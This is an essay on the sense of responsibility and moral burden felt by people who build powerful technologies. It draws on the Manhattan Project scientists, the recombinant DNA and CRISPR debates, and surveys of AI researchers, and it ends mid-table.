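# Felt responsibility and moral burden among people who build powerful technologies

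## What it means to feel responsible for a technology

Felt responsibility is a person's sense of being answerable for an outcome, whether or not that sense is accurate. People who build powerful technologies often feel it about the effects of those technologies, even when none of them alone decides the outcome. Some physicists felt it about the atomic bomb, some biologists felt it about genetic engineering, and many people now building artificial intelligence (AI) feel it about their own work. Philosophers ask how responsible such people are, while psychologists, who have mostly studied soldiers and nurses, ask how responsible people feel and how that feeling affects them.

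A hypothetical engineer works at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. She finds a better way to order the training data, and the next model writes noticeably better code for the same money. She has no vote on whether the company releases the model and no say in how customers use it. Six months after the release, a criminal uses it to write software that locks a hospital out of its patient records for three days. Nobody at the company connects the attack with her, but she lies awake over it and over what the next model might do.

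Other builders have quite different roles. Researchers look for new methods, often without knowing who will use them. Engineers turn the methods into a working model. Safety staff test the model and design its safeguards, and they can usually advise against a release but not stop it. Outside evaluators examine what the company allows and report their conclusions. Executives set the budget and the deadline and decide on the release. All of these people may say "I feel responsible" and feel it equally strongly, though some have far more power than others over what happens.

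### The kinds of responsibility

Part of the engineer's trouble is that "responsible" has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to the people and institutions behind AI systems.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to have. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions. The conditions behind the hospital attack were the model's skill at coding, the company's decision to release it, the criminal's intent and, say, a server that the hospital had failed to update. The engineer was a cause of the attack if these conditions would not have sufficed without the extra skill her work gave the model, but not if last year's model would have written the same malicious software. Passing the test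 does not make her the main cause, since the criminal and the executive who approved the release pass it too.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. For an engineer who trains a model, these are to make training work and, ideally, to report anything alarming she notices. Porter and colleagues propose that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A manager who orders her to guarantee that nobody will ever misuse the model gives her a duty she cannot perform, and one who sets a deadline that leaves no time for safety testing makes her duties conflict.

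Blame for a past harm requires more than having caused it. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally attributable to a person who caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Others may then ask that person for reasons. The person deserves resentment or punishment only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The engineer could have refused the work, though perhaps not without some sacrifice. She could foresee that a better coding model would help criminals as well as everyone else, but she could hardly foresee harm to this particular hospital. The conditions don't settle how specific the foresight has to be, which is a difficulty for any general-purpose technology. Whether she fell short of a duty depends on further facts. If she saw during training that the model had become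 good at breaking into computer systems and told nobody, others have grounds to blame her. Those grounds are much weaker if she reported it and the company then tested for it.

Legal liability is also a separate matter. In a negligence case, the hospital would have to show that somebody owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Courts can also hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong.

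Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help bring something about or to prevent it, and a person can have it before anything has gone wrong. Some of it comes with the job, but people also take on more than anyone has assigned them. Porter and colleagues treat this more open-ended kind as a virtue, a disposition to look out for those whom one's work puts at risk. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that the agencies and firms that deploy AI generally cannot judge its models and assumptions for themselves, so those who can have a duty to be candid about them. By that argument, the engineer owes something even if the hospital attack was in no way her fault, and establishing that she was blameless would not settle what she should do next.

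There is an obvious objection, which is that nobody can be responsible for what lies beyond their control. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand note how widely people share this assumption, and add that the control required may differ between blameworthiness, accountability and forward-looking responsibility. (Influence and control need a treatment of their own, later on.)

Vincent (2010) argues in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* that many quarrels about responsibility come from people using the word in different senses. A colleague tells the engineer that the attack is not her responsibility, meaning that release decisions are not her job. She answers that she made the attack possible, and both can be right. Porter and colleagues report that people so often move from cause to blame that NHS England, which runs the English health service, advises its patient-safety investigators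 to avoid the word "cause".

### Feeling it and having it

If felt and actual responsibility can come apart, there are four possible combinations. Each of these invented examples concerns blame for a past harm.

| | Is responsible | Is not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels responsible** | A tester skips a check to save a day. The released model then does what the check would have caught, and the tester feels guilty. | A programmer's code never made it into the final model. The programmer still feels at fault for what the model did. |
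| **Does not feel responsible** | An executive cuts the testing period against advice, and afterwards regards the harm as entirely the user's doing. | A technician maintains the office heating and gives no thought to the model's misuse. |

The table's columns are less clear-cut than they look. A researcher can ask people how responsible they feel, but whether they are responsible is a moral judgment, and reasonable people will place some builders in different columns. Even so, the table shows that neither can be inferred from the other, so whether builders lose sleep over their work is poor evidence of whether they are at fault.

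Other people's judgments are also an unreliable guide to whether someone is responsible. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues point out that only the driver was held criminally liable, although investigators had also documented engineering failures, and that prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving unit. They use the case to illustrate a "liability sink", where the person nearest the accident bears the legal consequences of decisions that others made earlier. An engineer who worked on such a car might bear some responsibility for the crash even if nobody accuses them.

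### Guilt, shame and fear

"Feeling responsible" is a loose description because several emotions can produce it, including guilt and shame. The usual distinction is that guilt is about an act ("I did something bad") and shame is about the self ("I am a bad person"). *When style meets strategy* (2026), a study of how people regulate these emotions, takes this distinction from earlier work and adds that guilt and shame overlap and depend heavily on context.

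Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, think this division between act and self is wrong. People can feel guilty about a trait, such as cowardice, and ashamed of one particular defect without condemning themselves altogether. On their account, to feel guilt a person must believe that she has done harm or is disposed to, and that she is responsible for it because she either intended it or could have prevented it. Shame requires only a painful gap between the person she is and the person she wanted to be. The engineer feels guilt if she thinks, "I could have warned someone about this and I didn't," and shame if she thinks, "I always assumed I would be the one who spoke up." Their account better fits builders who are troubled by something they failed to do, though the simpler division between act and self is enough for most purposes.

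Guilt depends on what a person believes, and the belief may be false. Miceli and Castelfranchi accept that people may feel a first pang of guilt just from thinking they caused harm. But people can lose the feeling once they become convinced that they neither intended the harm nor could have prevented it, even when they clearly helped cause it. This is why therapists who treat guilt often start by questioning the client's assumptions about responsibility.

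Fear is about what may happen, and people can feel it without believing they have any part in it. The engineer's neighbour, who has never trained a model, can be just as afraid of the next one. Moral burden is a broader term for the strain, over time, of holding oneself answerable. It may include guilt, shame, fear about where one's own work is leading, and the effort of working out what one owes.

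Suppose the staff of a lab rate their distress about AI from 0 to 10 in a survey, and four people answer 8. One skipped a test and regrets it. Another despises herself for staying when a friend resigned. The third is frightened for his children but thinks his job makes no difference. The fourth has worked eighty-hour weeks since spring and finds everything distressing. All four gave the same score for different kinds of distress, and only the first two blame themselves for anything.

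Adding the words "guilt" and "shame" to the questionnaire helps less than one might expect because, as *The Moralizing Effect* (2023) notes, laypeople do not consistently distinguish the two. The Test of Self-Conscious Affect, specialists' standard questionnaire for measuring how prone people are to each emotion, does not separate them well either. According to Miceli and Castelfranchi, its shame scale correlates strongly with both chronic shame and chronic guilt, while its guilt scale measures the wish to make amends and has little or no relation to feeling guilty. A better survey would ask people exactly what they think they did or failed to do, and whether they believe they could have prevented the result.

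Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* that clinicians who treated war veterans concentrated on fear, the natural response to nearly being killed, and gave too little attention to guilt and shame. Exposure to atrocities was associated with reliving the events and avoiding reminders of them, but apparently not with the constant alertness that follows mortal danger. In one study they review, guilt about combat accounted for 30% of the unique variance in a combined measure of reliving and avoidance, against 8% for the overall severity of post-traumatic stress. These correlations cannot prove that guilt caused the symptoms, but they are a good reason to ask about guilt separately.

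### Moral distress, moral injury and burnout

Discussions of demanding work now regularly use three clinical terms, rather loosely. One is moral distress, which the ethicist Andrew Jameton described in 1984, writing about nurses who know what is right but find that "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action" (wording from VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025, *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*). The term applies when a person has reached a moral judgment and something prevents them from acting on it. It leaves out dilemmas, where the person cannot tell what is right. Jameton excluded these to direct attention to the hospitals and colleagues who stood in the nurses' way.

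A safety tester meets both conditions if she is convinced that a release should wait two weeks and her manager overrules her. She meets them even if she is wrong, because she only has to believe that it should wait. A tester who cannot decide whether the release should wait does not meet them, however miserable he is. The engineer with the hospital on her mind does not meet them either, unless she thought she ought to do something and could not. *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury* (2024), a review of interview studies with health and social care workers, includes a lack of power, real or perceived, among the obstacles. VanderWeele and colleagues would widen the term to any distress that arises when an experience threatens a person's sense of right and wrong or of the goodness of people and institutions. Their definition is closer to ordinary speech, but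 it loses Jameton's distinction between not knowing what is right and not being allowed to do it.

Moral injury is graver and lasts longer, and it has two competing definitions. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for twenty years, argues in *Moral Injury* (2014) that it requires a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. Litz and colleagues define it as the lasting harm that can come from perpetrating, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's own deeply held moral beliefs. Shay says the definitions differ in who commits the violation, which is a leader in his definition and the injured person in theirs.

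Shay illustrates the second kind with an incident from Fallujah, Iraq. A Marine sniper found the enemy sniper who had been shooting at his unit and saw a baby strapped to the man's chest. The Marine believed that the rules of engagement permitted the shot and that his duty to the other Marines required it. He fired, and Shay expects him to remember it for life. A person can apparently suffer this kind of injury without breaking any rule he accepts.

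Betrayal is the easier kind of moral injury to picture in a company. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Injury*, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, gives the example of employees who joined Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, hoping to improve health care. The example fits Shay's definition well enough, though it isn't clinical evidence.

More recent definitions hold that moral distress becomes moral injury when it persists. VanderWeele and colleagues distinguish the two only by persistence. The British Medical Association defines moral injury as sustained distress that leads to impaired function or longer-term psychological harm, and *Moral injury in clinical and academic medicine* (2026) repeats that definition. Anyone who quotes a rate of moral injury should therefore say which definition and questionnaire it is based on. One review found 22 different measures in military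 populations alone.

All of these definitions start from something the person has already lived through, but much of what troubles AI builders has not happened and may never happen. An engineer who dreads a future catastrophe feels fear and perhaps a forward-looking duty, but calling her morally injured stretches the term. The case is stronger if she dreads it because her employer has just broken a safety promise she relied on, since that betrayal has already happened.

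Burnout results from chronic stress at work and need not involve a moral problem, so somebody who builds accounting software can have it. *We are still in it* (2026), a model of how burnout relates to moral injury, defines burnout by emotional exhaustion, cynicism or detachment, and a reduced sense of being effective. Exhaustion and detachment also occur in moral injury, so an observer can easily confuse the two. *Research Gaps and Recommendations to Guide Research on Assessment, Prevention, and Treatment* (2022) found that health research still needed studies of where they overlap and differ. *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* (2026), a review of research on clinicians, suggests rest and a lighter workload for people who are exhausted. For people who are morally injured, it suggests an acknowledgement that a wrong occurred and some assurance that the conditions behind it will change. If a lab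 sends the overruled safety tester on a month's holiday, she may come back rested but just as angry.

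## How atomic and genetic scientists dealt with their responsibility

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-documented case of scientists who made a weapon possible but did not make the decision to use it. Some of them tried to influence that decision. Their letters, petitions and votes from the weeks before Hiroshima survive, as do memoirs from decades later. In the 1970s, biologists became worried about their own experiments on DNA, and they were much more successful in restraining that work than the atomic scientists had been in restraining the use of the bomb.

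### Szilard and the letter of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that September while crossing a London street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, a large enough lump of the element would sustain the reaction. Szilard had read a novel by H.G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

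Leo Szilard learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

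As a precaution, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, proposing that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing. A month later Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the crucial neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia University, and they and Fermi asked a journal to hold back their papers. Joliot's laboratory refused to stay silent and published its results, which was enough to end the attempt. Szilard still wanted to withhold the Columbia papers, but the head of the physics department decided to publish them, partly because Rabi wrongly believed that the results had already leaked to Illinois.

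By July 1939 Szilard was worried about German access to uranium. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein, at first hoping to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had large quantities of it. The warning became a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. At first the letter produced only a committee and $6,000 for research. According to Szilard, nobody in America ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium before the spring of 1940. The project became a priority only after British physicists insisted that a uranium bomb could be built. Szilard helped to start the project, but nobody can say with much confidence how much later the bomb would have come without him.

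A sense of responsibility drew people into the work, and some of them later felt answerable for having succeeded. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* quotes the historian Martin Sherwin, who found it natural that many scientists came to think that they, rather than the military, "bore the ultimate responsibility for victory".

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be feasible. In a 1985 essay quoted in The Independent, he wrote that his first reflex was "to put the whole thing out of my mind". He joined the work because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapon.

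That March General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, describes Rotblat's shock at this, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

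Rotblat's departure put no pressure on anybody, and work on the bomb went on as before. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Max Born and Lise Meitner had refused to work on the bomb at all, but Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared, according to *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of a Rotblat biography. When Rotblat asked others why they had stayed, the most common answer was that they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Richard Feynman,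 then a young theorist at Los Alamos, later told the BBC that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined, according to CERN Courier. Robert Wilson, whose group Rotblat had worked in, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany fell.

Rotblat's account of leaving Los Alamos calls for some caution. He wrote it forty years later, and *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) describes the circumstances as "far more complicated than the moralistic account", though no less noble. Rotblat also wrote that a box containing all his documents vanished on the journey home, yet many of his Los Alamos papers are now in an archive in Cambridge.

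### The attempts to stop an attack on Japan

The main protest came from Chicago, where the project's Metallurgical Laboratory had solved most of its problems and the staff had time to argue. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany, chaired a committee of seven there that included Szilard. Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote in *The Franck Report* (1945) that scientists had once been able to disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but no longer could, because nuclear power was so much more dangerous than any earlier invention. The committee members also knew of a danger that the rest of mankind did not. They claimed a duty to speak, but no authority over policy. That duty is close to the duty of candour that Dent assigns to AI researchers.

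The Franck Report's argument was mostly strategic. Foreign physicists already knew the basic science and Russia was bound to find uranium, so the American lead would last a few years at most. A larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. Only an international agreement could do that, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was unlikely, they thought the case for an early attack was even weaker, since any delay in the arms race would give the United States time to increase its lead.

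The Franck Report also said that an unannounced attack might lead other nations "to regard us as a nascent Germany", a line that the Manhattan Project's censors blacked out. The historian Alex Wellerstein first published the censored passages in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012) and later deciphered this line from the original, though he is unsure of the word "nascent".

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) adds that Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising the committee for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

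Four senior scientists, Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, did advise the government directly. In their two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also denied having any special competence in political, social or military problems. The government had asked for their opinion, but the disclaimer is odd in a document that recommends dropping the bomb.

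In July the laboratory polled its scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 ballots from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| How should the new weapon be used? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
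| An experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| A public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

A reader can draw nearly opposite conclusions from these figures. Some 83% wanted some kind of demonstration before or instead of full use. But 61% chose an option that allowed the military to explode a bomb in Japan straight away, and the ballot did not specify what a "military demonstration" would destroy. Only 13% would have ruled out military use in the war altogether. The people who built the bomb were evidently much less united against its use than the famous protests suggest.

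The first version of Szilard's petition, dated 3 July, asked the president not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. Most of the chemists refused, telling him that the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took. Szilard disliked this argument because he had heard people in Germany excuse their inaction by calculating consequences. In his cover letter of 4 July, he reminded colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting, although Germans who protested had risked their lives. He added that the American public's ignorance of the bomb "increases our responsibility", since only the people working on it could object. He admitted that the chance of changing anything might be small, but he wanted the scientists' moral opposition on record.

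A milder version followed on 17 July, with 70 signatures including his own. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked that the country not use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, published surrender terms. Even then, it asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities involved before deciding. Another 67 people signed at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

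Some signers insisted on sending the petition through official channels, and Szilard reluctantly agreed. He gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves also looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard, but found none. Few of the signers kept working in the weapons industry after the war, because some could not get security clearance and others no longer wanted to make weapons.

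Truman might well have ignored the petition even if he had read it. Szilard had already met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that the bomb would make Russia more manageable and that Congress would want results for the two billion dollars spent. Walking back to the station, Szilard thought the world might be better off if he had been born in America and gone into politics, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics.

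### Guilt, pride and no regrets

Oppenheimer made the best-known confession in a 1947 lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World*, when he said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose." He had already told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands. In one of his later accounts, Truman replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it. Yet on a visit to Japan in 1960, Oppenheimer said he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success. He may have felt guilty about what the bomb did without wishing he had refused to build it.

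The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, was unimpressed by physicists' professions of guilt. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled him remarking that some people confess guilt in order to claim credit for the sin. Saying "I have this on my conscience" implies "I did this", which can be flattering. Public remorse is therefore a poor measure of responsibility, but it may still be sincere, and a man who exaggerates his importance may still have done something wrong. Oppenheimer had little need to exaggerate, since he had directed the Los Alamos laboratory and signed the advice to use the bomb. A junior chemist who expressed the same guilt would be more open to von Neumann's objection.

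Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, remembered reacting to Hiroshima first with satisfaction that the work had succeeded, then with horror at what it had done, and then with a conviction that it must never happen again. He nevertheless helped to develop the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, partly reasoning that somebody else would do it if he did not, and later said he still felt that he had done the wrong thing. In 1995, at 89, he publicly called on scientists in all countries to stop developing nuclear weapons.

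In Szilard's comic story "My Trial as a War Criminal" (1949, reprinted in *The Voice of the Dolphins and Other Stories*, 1961), the Soviet Union has won a third world war and tries him for his part in the bomb. The tribunal also convicts Truman, on the grounds that before 1945 it had not been customary to drop atomic bombs on cities. Szilard mocks the victors, but Wellerstein, in *Leo Szilard, war criminal?* (2014), thinks he was serious about the moral questions. Szilard did not think that his petition against using the bomb had obviously cleared him.

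Others felt little or no guilt. Luis Alvarez, who watched the Hiroshima explosion from an accompanying aircraft, wrote to his young son on the way home that the hope of preventing future wars tempered his regrets. Feynman recalled in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* that von Neumann had taught him he need not be responsible for the world he lived in, and that this had made him a happy man. His distress after the war was fear or despair rather than guilt. He would see people building a bridge and think it pointless, because bombs would soon destroy everything. Rotblat believed that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how their work was used. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson later found many designers at an American weapons laboratory similarly at ease.

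This testimony over-represents people who were troubled, wrote well, or both. The Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand people, many of whom did not know they were making a bomb, and very few recorded their feelings. Rotblat's "most" is one man's impression. The Chicago poll had a much better sample, but it measured views on policy, not guilt.

Scientists' memories can also be unreliable. Edward Teller, who had agreed to take Szilard's petition to Los Alamos, told an interviewer decades later that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of giving in. But in his July 1945 letter to Szilard, Teller argued that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He also wrote, "I have no hope of clearing my conscience." Both accounts may be true, since Oppenheimer may have persuaded Teller so thoroughly that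 he came to see the argument as his own. If the letter had not survived, historians would have counted Teller among the opponents of the attack.

### What the scientists did next

After Hiroshima, scientists who had been privately uneasy began to act politically. A British science editor wrote that scientists "do not disclaim responsibility; they insist upon taking it", in a passage quoted in Time's *International Heads Up*. At the end of August 1945, several hundred staff at Los Alamos formed the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. They drafted a statement warning that other countries would soon have bombs, that no defence existed, and that the world needed international control. Oppenheimer took it to Washington, where the administration declined to release it. Groups at the other sites joined them in what became the Federation of American Scientists, and the Chicago group founded the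 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited until he died in 1973.

The atomic scientists' clearest success was in Congress. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists went to Washington, briefed politicians and journalists, and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Rabinowitch had the Franck Report declassified to show that scientists had thought about these problems before the bombs fell. The McMahon Act became law in August 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge.

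Civilian control did not put scientists in charge or bring restraint. The act kept strict secrecy, and the commission went on making bombs. In 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but three months later Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

The push for international control failed. Oppenheimer was the leading scientist behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed an international authority to develop atomic energy. The United States took a revised plan to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected it, and in 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb. The scientists had correctly predicted that secrecy would fail, but this gave them no power over either government. In Britain, Rotblat helped found the Atomic Scientists Association. According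 to his *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), its vice-presidents included people close to the government, who blocked almost any anti-nuclear statement once Britain decided to make its own bomb.

He had more success with Pugwash, a series of private meetings named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957. The meetings grew out of a manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Einstein. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, attended the first meeting. Rotblat thought they would probably quarrel and go home, but they agreed on most things. Participants spoke for themselves rather than their governments, with no press present, and the meetings continued when the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan interrupted official contacts.

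Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash gave influential scientists on both sides of the Cold War a way to discuss arms control, and historians often credit it with preparing the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Its influence is hard to establish, because governments had their own reasons for signing. Meanwhile, the world's stockpile grew to more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Rotblat had retrained as a medical physicist so that his own research would do some good, but he wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose.

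### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berg had no good answer and put off the experiment.

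In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten others, including several leaders of the field, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The pause was voluntary and temporary, and as far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

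About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. Many disliked any restriction. Lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which reportedly made them take the task more seriously. After several days they agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed ordinary care, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules for its grant-holders in 1976.

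The disasters that people feared did not happen, and the NIH later relaxed the rules. Berg considered this a success, because the precautions had won public trust and let the science continue. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been baseless. The good safety record is consistent with both views, so it does not settle the disagreement.

The organisers of Asilomar also excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings from the discussion. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme that would use the new techniques. The public had not agreed to anything either, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for months while it held its own inquiry.

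### Doudna's sleepless nights

Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at Berkeley, helped to show in 2012 that a bacterial system called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Other laboratories soon used it to edit animals' genes. In *My whirlwind year with CRISPR* (2015) she wrote that by the spring of 2014 she was regularly lying awake, wondering whether she could justifiably stay out of "an ethical storm" over a technology she had helped to create. She had told herself that bioethicists were better placed to deal with it. In *A Crack in Creation* (2017), written with Samuel Sternberg, she describes a dream in which Hitler, with a pig's face and a pen in his hand, asks her to explain the technology.

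Nobody had yet done what she dreaded, so her responsibility was mostly forward-looking, and she acted on it. In January 2015 she brought together a small group in California, including Berg and David Baltimore, another signer of the 1974 letter. They called on scientists to hold off using the technique to make heritable changes in patients. Larger meetings followed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The 2015 appeal had not stopped him, and he had needed only modest equipment, a few collaborators and some willing couples. Most of the field condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

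### Why restraint worked in 1974, and what AI lacks

The biologists' greatest advantage was that they still controlled the experiments. Berg could cancel his own. By the summer of 1945 the Army controlled the bomb, and it could still have bombed Japan if all 150 scientists who voted in Chicago had resigned. The biologists also paused before anyone had built the thing they feared, whereas Szilard's colleagues objected when the work was almost finished and the government had spent two billion dollars on it.

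The war also made it harder for the physicists to pause. No general was telling the biologists that each week's delay would cost soldiers' lives, and no enemy seemed likely to win by ignoring their pause. The biologists could argue in public and check one another's claims, while secrecy kept the physicists from consulting even Congress. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The biologists' pause was also easy to accept because it covered a short list of experiments and everyone could see that better containment would end it.

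People in AI often propose an Asilomar of their own, but few of these conditions hold in their field. Private companies train the most capable models and compete to sell them, so a pause costs money and may send customers to a rival. In a 2008 essay on Asilomar, Berg warned that once scientists from corporations dominate a field, "it will simply be too late." Containment would also prevent less of the harm. A laboratory can study a dangerous bacterium for years without letting it escape, but companies build models to release them, and much of the possible harm comes from what customers do with them.

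The atomic comparison has a different weakness. In this comparison, scientists hand a weapon to politicians and then have no say. At a frontier lab, some of those who decide on a release are scientists themselves, and they have more power over their product than Oppenheimer had over the bomb. Most of their employees have far less. Opponents also have no single decision like Truman's to petition against, because companies release one model after another, each to a great many users at once. The nearest precedent for an agreement among rival labs to hold back is probably Szilard's in 1939, which ended when Joliot sent his paper to *Nature*.

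## What AI researchers and engineers say about their own responsibility

Most of what historians know about the atomic scientists' feelings comes from the few who wrote them down, often decades later. The people who build AI are easier to study because they are still working and social scientists can ask them. Since 2019 several teams have done so, some with questionnaires and others through long interviews with one or two dozen people. They mostly asked what builders worry about and who should be responsible for it, and less often whether builders feel responsible themselves.

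### The University College London survey

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London ran what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that they emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed answers from 4,260. Their response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 are only about 4.3% of those invited. Researchers with strong views on AI and society were presumably more likely to reply.

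About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Some were social scientists who study AI, and others used it as a tool in another field. A few may have worked at frontier labs, but the analysis groups respondents only by whether they worked in universities, companies or the public sector. The survey is therefore a much better guide to people who write papers about AI than to the few who train the largest models. It also took place before companies released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

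Among the researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks greater (Tech Brew, 2025). In a survey of the British public that the UCL team used for comparison, 28% thought the risks greater. Few of the researchers seem to think they have joined a harmful enterprise, though people can feel guilty even about a technology that does more good than harm.

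The most useful question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. Software failed to sort the answers sensibly, so the team sorted them by hand and gave each answer up to three labels. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The table gives the four most common worries and some rarer ones.

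| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
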